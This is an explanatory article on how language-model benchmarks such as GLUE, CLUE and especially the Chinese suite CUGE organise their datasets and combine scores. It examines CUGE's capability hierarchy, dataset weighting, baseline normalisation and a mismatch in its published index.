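# HELM, CUGE and FlagEval: how large evaluation suites for Chinese and general language models are organised

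## How language models were benchmarked before 2021

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests of how well a language model handles language, with rules for scoring and reporting the results. Three large ones are CUGE, which Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and several partners released in 2021; HELM, from Stanford University in 2022; and FlagEval, from BAAI in 2023. They differ mainly in how they organise their tests. CUGE groups datasets by task and tasks by capability, HELM measures every use case on several metrics where possible, and FlagEval uses capability, task and metric as three axes. The simpler benchmarks that preceded them consisted of a list of datasets and reported one average score.

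### Models, datasets, tasks and metrics

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text. It takes in text and returns either more text or numbers used to make a prediction. The models that led the benchmarks between 2018 and 2020, such as Google's BERT, mostly returned numbers. To use one on a particular problem, researchers added a small output layer and trained the model further on examples of that problem, a step called fine-tuning.

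COPA, for example, is a set of 1,000 English questions about cause and effect. The model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to pick the cause, either "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut." BERT with its extra layer gives each alternative a number and picks the one with the higher number. The dataset is the 1,000 questions with their correct answers, split into 400 for training, 100 for adjusting settings and 500 for testing. The task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect. The metric, the rule that turns the model's answers into a number, is the percentage of correct choices.

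Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. They trace the practice to the mid-1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored common tests for speech recognition and machine translation. Modern benchmarks usually have a leaderboard, a public ranking on a website. Entrants run their model on test items whose answers the organisers keep private, upload the predictions and receive a score.

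Four metrics recur in the literature. Accuracy is the percentage of items that a model gets right. Its useful range starts at the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for questions with two options and 25% for questions with four.

F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds). It is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model needs both. For questions whose answer is a phrase, F1 measures the overlap of words:

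F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the prediction + words in the reference answer)

*SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, made the word-overlap version of F1 standard. Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD's rules ignore the article "the", so the model's answer has four words, the reference has two, and they share two. F1 is therefore 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 67%. Exact match, a stricter metric that accepts only an identical answer, gives zero. The best F1 on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to 95.38 in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

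BLEU, the usual metric for machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, used for summaries, measures how much of the reference summary appears in the output. Both range from 0 to 100, but scores rarely approach 100 because a good translation may use quite different words from the reference. *CUGE* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reports results for four models, with scores from 9.1 to 26.2 BLEU on translation and from 33.1 to 35.9 ROUGE on summarisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the correlation with human judgement as low to medium for BLEU and medium for ROUGE, compared with very high for exact match.

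### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), set the pattern for later benchmarks. It combines nine existing English datasets. A model has to judge, for instance, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE scores most of the datasets by accuracy and adds F1 where one answer is much more common than the other. In a collection of question pairs from Quora, for example, 63% of the pairs do not match in meaning, so a program that always answered "no" would reach about 63% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

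GLUE averages a model's results on nine datasets to get an overall score, which determines the model's rank on the leaderboard. If a dataset has two metrics, GLUE averages those first. This makes GLUE a flat benchmark, with no grouping between the individual datasets and the overall score. GLUE also has a diagnostic set for finer-grained analysis, with 1,100 handmade examples tagged for phenomena such as double negation or world knowledge, but its results don't count towards the overall score.

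By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore built a harder benchmark, *SuperGLUE*. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose the rest from about 30 proposals from the field, discarding those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Each task also needed an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement, which counted against text generation because BLEU and ROUGE have known problems. The final set had eight tasks, including COPA. They again used the plain mean as the overall score, because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting the tasks. Their best BERT-based system scored 71.5, while humans scored 89.8. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human level.

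### CLUE

In *CLUE*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) applied the same design to Chinese, aiming to use text originally written in Chinese. Their results support having a separate Chinese benchmark. XLNet-mid, a model that splits text with a method common for English, did poorly at extracting answers from Chinese passages, which have no spaces between words.

The team set five criteria for tasks. They should vary in type, text length and amount of training data, be well defined, be hard but solvable, and be close to practical uses. Ideally, they should also involve something peculiar to Chinese, such as four-character idioms. The team asked Chinese researchers for datasets and received several, but public material was scarcer than in English, and the team made two of the final nine datasets itself (CLUEWSC2020 and CSL). It also made two classification datasets harder by removing items that a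 very small model could solve.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Test items | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Put a news title into one of 15 categories | 10,000 | 59.5 | 71.0 |
| IFLYTEK | Put an app description into one of 119 categories | 2,600 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 290 | 81.4 | 98.0 |
| AFQMC | Decide whether two customer questions mean the same | 3,900 | 76.6 | 81.0 |
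| CSL | Decide whether all the keywords given for an abstract are genuine | 3,000 | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| OCNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 3,000 | 78.2 | 90.3 |
| CMRC 2018 | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 4,900 | 76.6 | 92.4 |
| ChID | Choose the idiom that fills a gap | 23,000 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| C³ | Answer multiple-choice questions on a text or dialogue | 3,900 | 73.3 | 96.0 |

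CLUE's overall score is the average of its nine task scores, which are exact match for CMRC 2018 and accuracy for the other eight. The best model, a large BERT variant called RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, scored 74.90, while humans scored 85.09. Some of the missing points may have little to do with language skill. TNEWS is hard for people too, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because a headline can belong under both finance and technology, while the dataset accepts only one label.

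### What a plain average does to the ranking

An average of nine percentages looks harmless. The trouble becomes plain once a benchmark includes text generation and BLEU joins accuracy in the same sum, as in this invented case:

| | Reading comprehension (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 | 12 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 18 | 49 |

Model B's translation score is 50% higher than Model A's, while Model A's reading score is only 10% higher than Model B's. Model A still has the higher average, because it leads by eight points of accuracy and trails by only six points of BLEU. Yao and colleagues attribute this to BLEU scores being small compared with F1 scores, but the spread between models matters more than the size of the scores. If 50 were added to both BLEU scores, Model A's average would still be one point higher. Small scores do tend to have small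 spreads, however. Among the four models in the CUGE results, reading-comprehension accuracy varies by 45 points and translation BLEU by 17, so reading would affect a plain average more than twice as much as translation, without anyone having chosen that weighting.

GLUE had the same problem in a milder form. It scores grammaticality with the Matthews correlation, on which uninformed guessing earns 0, while guessing on a balanced two-way task scored by accuracy earns 50. Even on a shared metric, the same score can be adequate for one task and inadequate for another. Raji and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who objected in 2012 that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone who means to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more.

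### Reliability, construct validity and contamination

Reliability is how far a score or ranking stays the same when incidental choices change, such as which items or datasets are in the test. In CLUE's results, for example, RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base averages 71.17 and RoBERTa-large 71.01. The smaller model ranks higher only because of CLUEWSC2020, where it leads by 9.6 points, or about 28 of 290 questions. Without that dataset, the averages are 71.05 and 72.08, and the larger model ranks higher. With so few questions, each model's score on CLUEWSC2020 has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

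Construct validity is how well a test measures the capability it is named after. Even a repeatable score can lack it. SuperGLUE includes an additional test for gender bias, Winogender, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Its gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both sentences, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 100. BERT scored 97.8 on parity, but its accuracy was 51.7, about the same as random guessing. Wang and colleagues warn that high parity is meaningless without high accuracy.

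The check is less direct for broader capabilities such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure the way they measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic requirements. Scores on different tests of the same capability should correlate across models (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that capability from others (discriminant validity).

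Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. A model that has already seen the questions may be recalling answers when it appears to be reasoning. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large collection of web text for training models, for the test inputs of the GLUE datasets and found between under 2% and over 50% of them word for word, depending on the dataset. These inputs appeared without their answers, which is less damaging than if the answers had leaked too but can still distort scores. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked 82 datasets against four training collections and found that 67 were mostly absent. GLUE and SuperGLUE kept the test answers private for some datasets, but this doesn't keep questions taken from the public web out of training data.

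### Two complaints about the flat benchmark

Yao and colleagues raised two complaints against benchmarks of this kind. The first is that a list of datasets does not show which capabilities it covers. CLUE groups its nine datasets by whether the input is a single sentence, a pair of sentences, or a passage with a question. To find out whether it tests causal reasoning, for example, a reader has to check each dataset. The grouping also does not reveal gaps, such as the lack of any task that asks a model to compose a text. Raji and colleagues make a similar criticism of GLUE. In their view, its tasks reflect what researchers found interesting at the time and do not systematically map the skills that understanding requires. They name negation as a gap. This is slightly unfair, since GLUE's diagnostic set includes examples of negation, but results on that set do not affect a model's place on the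 leaderboard.

The second complaint is that one average hides where a model is weak. ALBERT-tiny, a model with about a twentieth of BERT-base's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averages 56.0 on CLUE against BERT-base's 69.2. These averages don't show that ALBERT-tiny matches BERT-base on CLUEWSC2020 and trails by three points on TNEWS, but falls 33 points behind on C³ and 39 on ChID, which both test reading comprehension. CLUE published all nine task scores, but it gave no overall score for reading comprehension and ranked models by the average.

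## CUGE, 2021: datasets placed under tasks and capabilities

CUGE (Chinese Language Understanding and Generation Evaluation) puts two layers between the single dataset and the overall score. The idea came from school examinations. In *Problems and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Evaluation*, Dong, Sui and colleagues (2021) objected to flat benchmarks on much the same grounds as Yao and colleagues later that year. They wanted evaluators, like examiners, to start from a syllabus, a list of the capabilities to test that relates machine skills to human ones, and then choose tasks that cover it without gaps or overlaps. Qingxiu Dong and Zhifang Sui, both at Peking University, also worked on CUGE.

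### From seven capabilities to 21 datasets

Yao and colleagues derived seven capabilities from the syllabus of China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, and from the state of language research. Some, such as reading and mathematics, resemble parts of a school exam, while others, such as retrieval and dialogue, look more like research fields. The team then chose common research tasks for each capability, and one or two datasets for each task. The December 2021 version had 17 tasks and 19 datasets.

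| Capability | Task | What the model has to do | Datasets (test items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding: word and sentence level | Word segmentation | Mark where words begin and end | PKU-SEG (9,900), WordSeg-Weibo (8,600) |
| | Segmentation and part-of-speech tagging | Also label each word as noun, verb and so on | PKU-SEGPOS (4,800) |
| | Classical poetry matching | Pick the poem that fits a modern description | CCPM (2,700) |
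| | Named entity recognition | Find diseases, drugs and other medical terms | CMeEE (3,000) |
| | Relation extraction | Say how two companies in a news item are related | FinRE (3,700) |
| Language understanding: discourse level | Humour detection | Spot the funny lines in a sitcom | SPR (4,800) |
| | Story cloze | Choose the missing sentence of a children's story | ClozeT (300) |
| | Reading comprehension | Answer multiple-choice questions on a text | C³ (3,800) |
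| Information acquisition and question answering | Reverse dictionary | Give the word for a definition | WantWords (19,000) |
| | Open-domain question answering | Answer questions from a knowledge base | KBQA (600) |
| | Document retrieval | Rank web pages for a search query | Sogou-Log (1,000) |
| Language generation | Summarisation | Shorten a microblog post or a product text | LCSTS (700), CEPSUM (5,000) |
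| | Data-to-text generation | Write an advertisement from a table of clothing features | E-Reviews (3,000) |
| Conversational interaction | Knowledge-driven conversation | Reply in a chat about film, music or travel | KdConv (9,000) |
| Multilingualism | Machine translation | Translate between English and Chinese | WMT20-EnZh (4,000) |
| | Cross-lingual summarisation | Summarise an English text in Chinese | NCLS-EnZh (3,000) |
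| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematical computation | Solve word problems | Math23k (1,000) |

In CCPM, the model reads a description in modern Chinese and chooses the matching classical poem from four candidates. The material comes from a website that publishes classical poems alongside modern translations.

C³, the multiple-choice reading test that CLUE also uses, takes its questions from exams in Chinese as a second language. CUGE gives it a place in its hierarchy under reading comprehension, which falls under discourse-level understanding.

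Math23k consists of word problems from online education websites. A problem might give the price of three pencils and ask for the price of seven, which can be solved with one equation in one unknown. The dataset includes the equation along with the answer, but CUGE scores only the answer, by accuracy.

In April 2022 the team added two datasets, bringing CUGE to 18 tasks and 21 datasets. The CUGE repository on GitHub lists them as YACLC, a dataset for correcting grammatical errors from Beijing Language and Culture University, and GCRC, a reading-comprehension dataset from Shanxi University. GCRC takes its questions from the gaokao, the exam that also informed CUGE's framework.

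### An earlier set of capabilities

Six months before the CUGE paper, members of the same team described an earlier version of the benchmark in *CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021). That version had 40 datasets and, like the later one, seven capabilities, but most of the capabilities were different. *CPM-2* also introduced a Chinese-English language model with 11 billion parameters and tested it on part of the benchmark.

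| Dataset | Capability in June 2021 | Capability in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| CCPM | Recall | Language understanding: word and sentence level |
| C³ | Comprehension | Language understanding: discourse level |
| Math23k | Calculation | Mathematical reasoning |
| WMT20 | Cross-lingual | Multilingualism |
| LCSTS | Summarisation | Language generation |
| AdGen, later E-Reviews | Generation | Language generation |
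| LCQMC (do two questions mean the same?) | Classification | Dropped |

Some of these changes only reword a label, but others alter what a score is supposed to show. Summarisation became a task instead of a capability, and classification, which describes the form of an answer more than a skill, was dropped. Poetry matching changed the most. In June it tested whether a model could memorise and apply literary knowledge such as famous quotations, poems and idioms, but by December it tested understanding of words and sentences. CPM-2 scored 91.6 on CCPM in both papers, so the same score was presented first as evidence of recall and later as evidence of understanding.

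The later list of capabilities is tidier, but both versions reflect the team's judgement about how to sort the datasets. The models' scores did not require either arrangement.

### The lite version and the platform

Running all of CUGE took a lot of computation and storage in 2021. The usual method was to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each dataset, and Zhang and colleagues note that one copy of a very large model could take up hundreds of gigabytes. Some training sets are also very large, with 21 million sentence pairs for translation and 8 million items for document retrieval. The team therefore offered a lite version with one dataset per capability: CCPM, C³, Sogou-Log, LCSTS, KdConv, WMT20-EnZh and Math23k. An earlier lite version, from June 2021, had six datasets because it did not include KdConv.

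Yao and colleagues say they selected the most representative task for each capability, and then the most representative dataset for that task. Sogou-Log is an odd choice for "information acquisition and question answering". It consists of records from a Chinese search engine, with queries, page titles and users' clicks, and the model has to rank the pages, not answer questions. A model's lite score under this heading therefore doesn't measure question answering.

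Results on Sogou-Log also show how much a capability score can depend on the training method. Zhang and colleagues adapted CPM-2 to the same datasets by fine-tuning and by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short string of artificial symbols added to the input. On most datasets, prompt tuning scored no more than about two points below fine-tuning, but on Sogou-Log one of the two ranking metrics fell from 36.3 to 30.3. The researchers suspect that the training objective for this dataset, which differs from the others, is hard to optimise with prompt tuning. CUGE's entrants upload only their predictions and can choose their own training method, so a reader of the lite leaderboard could easily mistake such a drop for a weakness in finding information.

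The full platform lets users build their own leaderboards. Someone choosing a model for customer service, for instance, could select dialogue and summarisation and ignore poetry. This is useful, but it also makes flattering comparisons easier to pick. Dong and colleagues had complained that researchers used the datasets that suited their model and then claimed the best result. The lite leaderboard limits this problem by giving everyone a common ranking.

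Before submitting, entrants must accept an honour code that forbids any use of human labels for the test set. Yao and colleagues also encourage them to publish their code and a technical report. The honour code can deter deliberate cheating, but it does not address contamination, which is a considerable risk because CUGE consists mainly of datasets that others had already published.

Yao and colleagues state that the platform implements only part of the design. They planned to host new datasets, each with its own leaderboard, and to revise CUGE's selection every year. They describe discussion forums as available in one part of the paper and as a future feature in another.

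### Proposed checks on the datasets

Yao and colleagues wanted to judge every dataset on reliability, difficulty and validity, three properties that educational psychologists use for exams. Difficulty includes how well a dataset distinguishes between models. They did not say how to measure these properties, and called doing so an open research problem.

Dong and colleagues had been more specific. They listed twelve principles, four for each property, and attached measures to some of them:

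- Scores should agree with human judgement, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings.
- Scores should differ enough between models. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- The best model should stay below 90 points out of 100 for at least two years.

CCPM does badly on the last two criteria. Its scores across the four models in CUGE's first results have a coefficient of variation under 2%, compared with over 40% for Math23k. CPM-2 had also scored 91.6 on it, above the limit of 90, before the CUGE paper appeared. Four models are too few for a firm verdict, particularly as three are different sizes of Google's mT5. Still, CCPM is the lite version's only dataset for understanding at word and sentence level, and it hardly separates a model with 300 million parameters from one with 13 billion.

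Another principle is that two datasets for the same skill should rank models in the same order. Dong and colleagues use word segmentation as their example. If the rankings differ, at least one dataset fails to reflect the true order and may instead measure something narrower, such as segmentation of text that is mostly news. CUGE includes two word segmentation datasets, PKU-SEG from the *People's Daily* and WordSeg-Weibo from social media, and averages their scores. Dong and colleagues had called averaging a reluctant compromise when LUGE, another Chinese benchmark, used it for two sentiment datasets that ranked two models in opposite orders.

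ClozeT would also be worth checking. Dong and colleagues cite research on an English story-completion test in which a program reached 72.4% accuracy without reading the story, using only the two possible endings. The wrong endings had a recognisable style, with more negative words. ClozeT's wrong endings could have similar patterns, because paid annotators wrote them by changing a correct sentence from a children's story to contradict common sense. A simple test would be to hide the stories and see how well a model still does.

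### Problems with the grouping

CUGE places word segmentation and poetry matching under the same capability because both involve short pieces of text, but they have little else in common. Segmentation requires a model to know where Chinese words begin and end. Poetry matching requires it to connect modern Chinese with the classical language, which a model can do without much analysis if it remembers the poem and its translation. The same group also includes medical terms and relations between companies, so a low score for the group could mean several different things. In the lite version, the group contains only CCPM, the poetry-matching dataset, so the score does not cover segmentation.

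Mathematical reasoning contains only one dataset, Math23k, even in the full version of CUGE. Math23k has no geometry, probability or proofs, and Zhang and colleagues describe its problems as meant for elementary school students. The older label, "calculation", was narrower and fitted the dataset better. Without a second dataset, CUGE also cannot show whether a model that does well on Math23k does well on other mathematics. Conversational interaction also has only one dataset, which contains chats about three subjects.

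Placing each dataset under one capability also makes scores harder to interpret when a task needs several. In NCLS-EnZh, a model has to summarise an English text in Chinese, and CUGE counts the dataset under multilingualism. A model may fail because it misreads the English or because it summarises badly, but both failures lower its multilingualism score and neither affects its language generation score. Readers could partly separate the two causes themselves by comparing the model's scores on translation and Chinese summarisation, which CUGE publishes at least for models that have run the full version. Math23k is a similar case, because a model has to understand the wording of a problem before it can calculate anything.

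Despite these faults, the hierarchy is useful for seeing what the benchmark contains. For example, CUGE's table shows at a glance that only one dataset tests mathematics. The labels are a less dependable guide to what a model can do.

### Use after 2021

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models and called CLUE and CUGE two of the most widely used Chinese benchmarks. Their examples support this claim better for CLUE, for which they name three models from different developers. For CUGE they name only CPM-2, which came from Tsinghua and BAAI, the institutions that also developed the benchmark.

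The next documented use of CUGE was to evaluate CPM-Ant, a later model of the same family with 10 billion parameters. Hugging Face's documentation page, *CPMAnt*, dates its release to September 2022. According to *cpm live*, the CPM-Live project's own page, CPM-Ant achieved the best result on three of six CUGE tasks, against CPM-2 and Inspur's much larger Yuan 1.0. Its developers had trained only 6.3 million parameters for these tasks, while CPM-2 and Yuan 1.0 had all of their parameters adjusted. In 2026, the Hugging Face documentation still described CPM-Ant by its CUGE results. This evidence suggests that CUGE was used in practice, but narrowly and mostly by people close to its makers.

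The latest dated entry in the CUGE repository is the announcement of YACLC and GCRC on 14 April 2022, with a note that the benchmark is still under construction. It is unclear whether the website still runs.

In *MoodBench 1.0*, Jing, Hou and colleagues (2025) cite CUGE and FlagEval as examples of structured evaluation and use a similar layered structure to test chatbots that offer emotional companionship. They criticise CUGE for not grading its tasks by difficulty, which makes it hard to see at what level a model begins to fail. MoodBench therefore sorts the tasks for each ability into low, medium and high difficulty, from simple recognition to open-ended situations. They also object that existing suites do not break complex abilities into parts, test each part and combine the results with weights. But MoodBench too is short of data in places. Of its 60 datasets, ten test whether a model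 recognises emotions and only one tests whether it can help to manage them.

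## How CUGE turns dataset scores into one index

CUGE gives a model a score for each dataset, task and capability, and one overall number, the CUGE Index. The index has to combine BLEU with accuracy, which distorts a plain average. To correct for this, Yao and colleagues proposed dividing every score by that of a fixed baseline model. However, their published index does not follow this method, and the method can make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline.

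### The stated method

The baseline is mT5-Small, the 300-million-parameter version of Google's multilingual model mT5. Yao and colleagues chose it because it can both understand and generate text. If a model scores p on a dataset and mT5-Small scores b, the model's normalised score is 100 × p/b, so mT5-Small itself always gets 100. On translation, for example, CPM-2 scores 26.2 BLEU and mT5-Small 9.1, so CPM-2's normalised score is 288.

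Three rounds of averaging follow:

- task score = mean of the normalised scores on the task's datasets
- capability score = mean of the capability's task scores
- CUGE Index = mean of the seven capability scores

Some datasets have two metrics, and the CUGE paper does not explain how to combine them. The earlier figures from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with averaging the two ratios of model score to baseline score. On AdGen, the advertisement-writing dataset, mT5-XXL (13 billion parameters) scores 9.8 on BLEU against the baseline's 10.2, and 68.7 against 32.3 on Distinct, which measures how varied the wording is. Its normalised score for the dataset is 154.

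### How much each dataset counts

Averaging in layers gives the datasets very different weights. Math23k is the only dataset under mathematical reasoning, so it makes up 1/7 of the index. PKU-SEG is one of two datasets for word segmentation, which is one of six tasks at word and sentence level, so its weight is 1/7 × 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/84. In a flat average of the 21 datasets in the April 2022 version, each would count for 1/21.

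| Capability | Datasets | Share of a flat average | Share of the CUGE Index | Weight of one dataset in CUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: word and sentence level | 7 | 33.3% | 14.3% | 1/84 or 1/42 |
| Understanding: discourse level | 4 | 19.0% | 14.3% | 1/42 or 1/21 |
| Information acquisition and question answering | 3 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1/21 |
| Language generation | 3 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1/28 or 1/14 |
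| Conversational interaction | 1 | 4.8% | 14.3% | 1/7 |
| Multilingualism | 2 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 1/14 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1 | 4.8% | 14.3% | 1/7 |

The argument for averaging in layers is that a flat average gives more weight to the kinds of task that have more datasets. With a flat average, a third of CUGE's total would come from tasks on short pieces of text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, also averages its tests within categories and then across them, so that categories with more tests don't dominate.

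The drawback is that a dataset's weight depends on how many other datasets it is grouped with. When the CUGE team added the reading-comprehension dataset GCRC in April 2022, the weight of C³ fell from 1/21 to 1/42, although C³ itself had not changed. Math23k counts twelve times as much as PKU-SEG only because no other dataset is grouped with it.

Artificial Analysis lists the weight of each test in its newer index, so readers don't have to work it out from a hierarchy. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which combines nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and each test for between 5% and 15%.

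### The published results

Yao and colleagues tested four models on the lite version, which weights its seven datasets equally. CPM-2's results come from a fine-tuned model, according to the CUGE repository. The normalised scores are in brackets.

| Dataset | mT5-Small | mT5-Large | mT5-XXL | CPM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPM (poetry matching) | 87.70 (100) | 89.90 (103) | 90.60 (103) | 91.60 (104) |
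| C³ (reading comprehension) | 41.50 (100) | 56.30 (136) | 86.40 (208) | 86.10 (207) |
| Sogou-Log (document retrieval) | 29.20 (100) | 31.65 (108) | 35.90 (123) | 35.90 (123) |
| LCSTS (summarisation) | 33.10 (100) | 34.40 (104) | 34.80 (105) | 35.90 (108) |
| KdConv (conversation) | 8.76 (100) | 9.76 (111) | 12.68 (145) | 13.12 (150) |
| WMT20-EnZh (translation) | 9.10 (100) | 11.10 (122) | 24.00 (264) | 26.20 (288) |
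| Math23k (word problems) | 18.40 (100) | 34.30 (186) | 61.60 (335) | 69.40 (377) |
| **Published CUGE Index** | **100** | **117** | **152** | **157** |

Yao and colleagues state that they calculated the index from the normalised scores. The numbers do not bear this out. For CPM-2, the seven normalised scores average 194, not 157. Recalculating the index for each model gives the following:

| | mT5-Small | mT5-Large | mT5-XXL | CPM-2 |
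|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | 100 | 117 | 152 | 157 |
| Stated method: average of the normalised scores | 100 | 124 | 183 | 194 |
| Sum of the raw scores, divided by mT5-Small's sum | 100 | 117 | 152 | 157 |

The published figures match the last row exactly. CPM-2's seven raw scores total 358.22 and mT5-Small's total 227.76, and 358.22/227.76 is 1.57. Someone probably added up the columns before dividing, when they should have divided first.

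The order of the two steps matters because dividing every total by the same 227.76 only changes the units. The published index is therefore a plain average of raw scores, which normalisation was meant to replace. This is equivalent to averaging the normalised scores with each dataset weighted by the baseline's raw score on it. Poetry matching gets 38.5% of the weight, mathematics 8.1% and translation 4.0%, whereas the stated method gives each 14.3%.

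Zhang and colleagues had apparently used the stated method in June 2021, when the index did not yet include KdConv. They reported 126 for mT5-Large and 190 for mT5-XXL, which match the averages of the normalised scores, and 198 for CPM-2, for which the same calculation gives 201. CPM-2's index fell from 198 to 157 in the half year between the two papers, although its raw scores had not changed. Adding KdConv accounts for only a small part of the drop.

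The published index and the stated method rank the four models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that the index is robust, because almost any formula would produce that ranking. Each larger mT5 beats the smaller ones on all seven datasets, and CPM-2 matches or beats mT5-XXL on every dataset except C³, where it trails by 0.3 points. The gaps between the models do change. CPM-2 leads mT5-XXL by 5 points in the published index and by 11 under the stated method.

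### What a weak baseline does

Even if the index were calculated correctly, the baseline's score on each dataset would limit how much a model could gain from it. mT5-Small already gets 87.7 on poetry matching, so a perfect model would get a normalised score of only 114 (100/87.7). On Math23k, mT5-Small gets 18.4, so a perfect model would get 543 (100/18.4). A perfect score could therefore add 2 points to the index for poetry matching and 63 points for mathematics.

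Much of this difference comes from counting right answers instead of wrong ones. On poetry matching, CPM-2 makes about a third fewer errors than the baseline (8.4% against 12.3%), but its normalised score is only 104. On Math23k, it makes 62% fewer errors, and its normalised score is 377. The percentage reduction in errors is therefore about twice as large on Math23k as on poetry matching, while the gain in normalised score is 277 points against 4.

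Under the stated method, CPM-2's index is 94 points above the baseline's, and mathematics and translation account for 66 of those points. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues note in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) that a few outlier tasks can easily dominate an average. Dividing by a weak baseline makes such outliers more likely. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which similarly averages relative improvements over a baseline, also warns that a single result can contribute a large relative change when the baseline score is small.

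A low baseline score also makes the index less precise. Math23k has 1,000 test questions, so the margin of error on mT5-Small's 18.4% is about plus or minus 2.4 points. CPM-2's index would be 202 if mT5-Small's true accuracy were 16.0%, and 188 if it were 20.8%. This uncertainty comes entirely from the baseline and would affect every model's index.

Because the normalised scores compare a model with mT5-Small, they are also easy to misread as a profile of the model's strengths. Yao and colleagues observe that improvement is very uneven across capabilities, with language generation gaining much less than multilingualism. CPM-2, for example, has normalised scores of 108 for language generation and 288 for multilingualism. But mT5-Small is a poor translator, so CPM-2 could be far ahead of it and still not translate well. CPM-2's lowest normalised score, 104, is for poetry matching, even though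 it gets more than 90% right on that task.

### When the baseline decides the winner

With less one-sided results than CUGE's, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Suppose that Model A scores 80 and 10 on two tests, and Model B scores 40 and 16:

| | Raw scores | Average with baseline (40, 10) | Average with baseline (80, 5) | Geometric mean of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80, 10 | (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.50 | (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.50 | √(80 × 10) = 28.3 |
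| Model B | 40, 16 | (1.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.30 | (0.5 + 3.2) / 2 = 1.85 | √(40 × 16) = 25.3 |

Model A ranks higher with one baseline and Model B with the other, although neither model's answers have changed. A baseline that scores low on the second test raises every model's ratio on that test, which favours the model that does better on it.

Computer engineers ran into this problem decades earlier, when they compared machines by their speed on several programs relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. To calculate it, one multiplies the n values and takes the nth root. The baseline then cancels out:

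geometric mean of (p/b) = (geometric mean of p) / (geometric mean of b)

All models share the same denominator, so changing the baseline rescales their scores without changing their order. Model A wins by 12% with any baseline. The same holds if the geometric mean replaces the arithmetic mean at each of CUGE's layers.

With geometric means, CUGE's lite results would give scores of 122 for mT5-Large, 167 for mT5-XXL and 173 for CPM-2. CPM-2 would lead mT5-XXL by 4.1% whichever model was the baseline. Under CUGE's stated method, the lead is 5.9% when mT5-Small is the baseline and 4.2% when mT5-XXL is the baseline.

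The arithmetic mean of normalised scores favours repeated gains on one test over gains spread across several, which is another reason to prefer the geometric mean. Suppose a model starts at the baseline on two tests. If it doubles its score on both, its normalised scores are 2 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 2. If it doubles its score on one test twice, they are 4 and 1, and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. The geometric mean is 2 in both cases. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, points out this bias in the arithmetic mean and concludes that normalising to a baseline is "unnecessary at best" for measuring performance.

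### Limits of the geometric mean

The debate continued after 1986, and Nematallah lists papers from 1988 and 2024 that favour the harmonic mean for measures of computer speed. Nematallah proposes choosing the mean based on what the score is for. The geometric mean is right if equal percentage changes should count equally, but the arithmetic mean may be better for equal absolute changes.

Percentages suit processors because a program that runs twice as fast takes half the time, whatever its length. The case is less clear for language tests, where a rise from 2% to 4% accuracy doubles the score, as does a rise from 45% to 90%, but few people would call the two gains equal. The ranking of two models can also depend on whether one averages their accuracies or their error rates. If one model scores 90% on each of two tests and another scores 99% and 80%, the first has the higher geometric mean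 accuracy (90% against 89%), but the second has the lower geometric mean error rate (4.5% against 10%).

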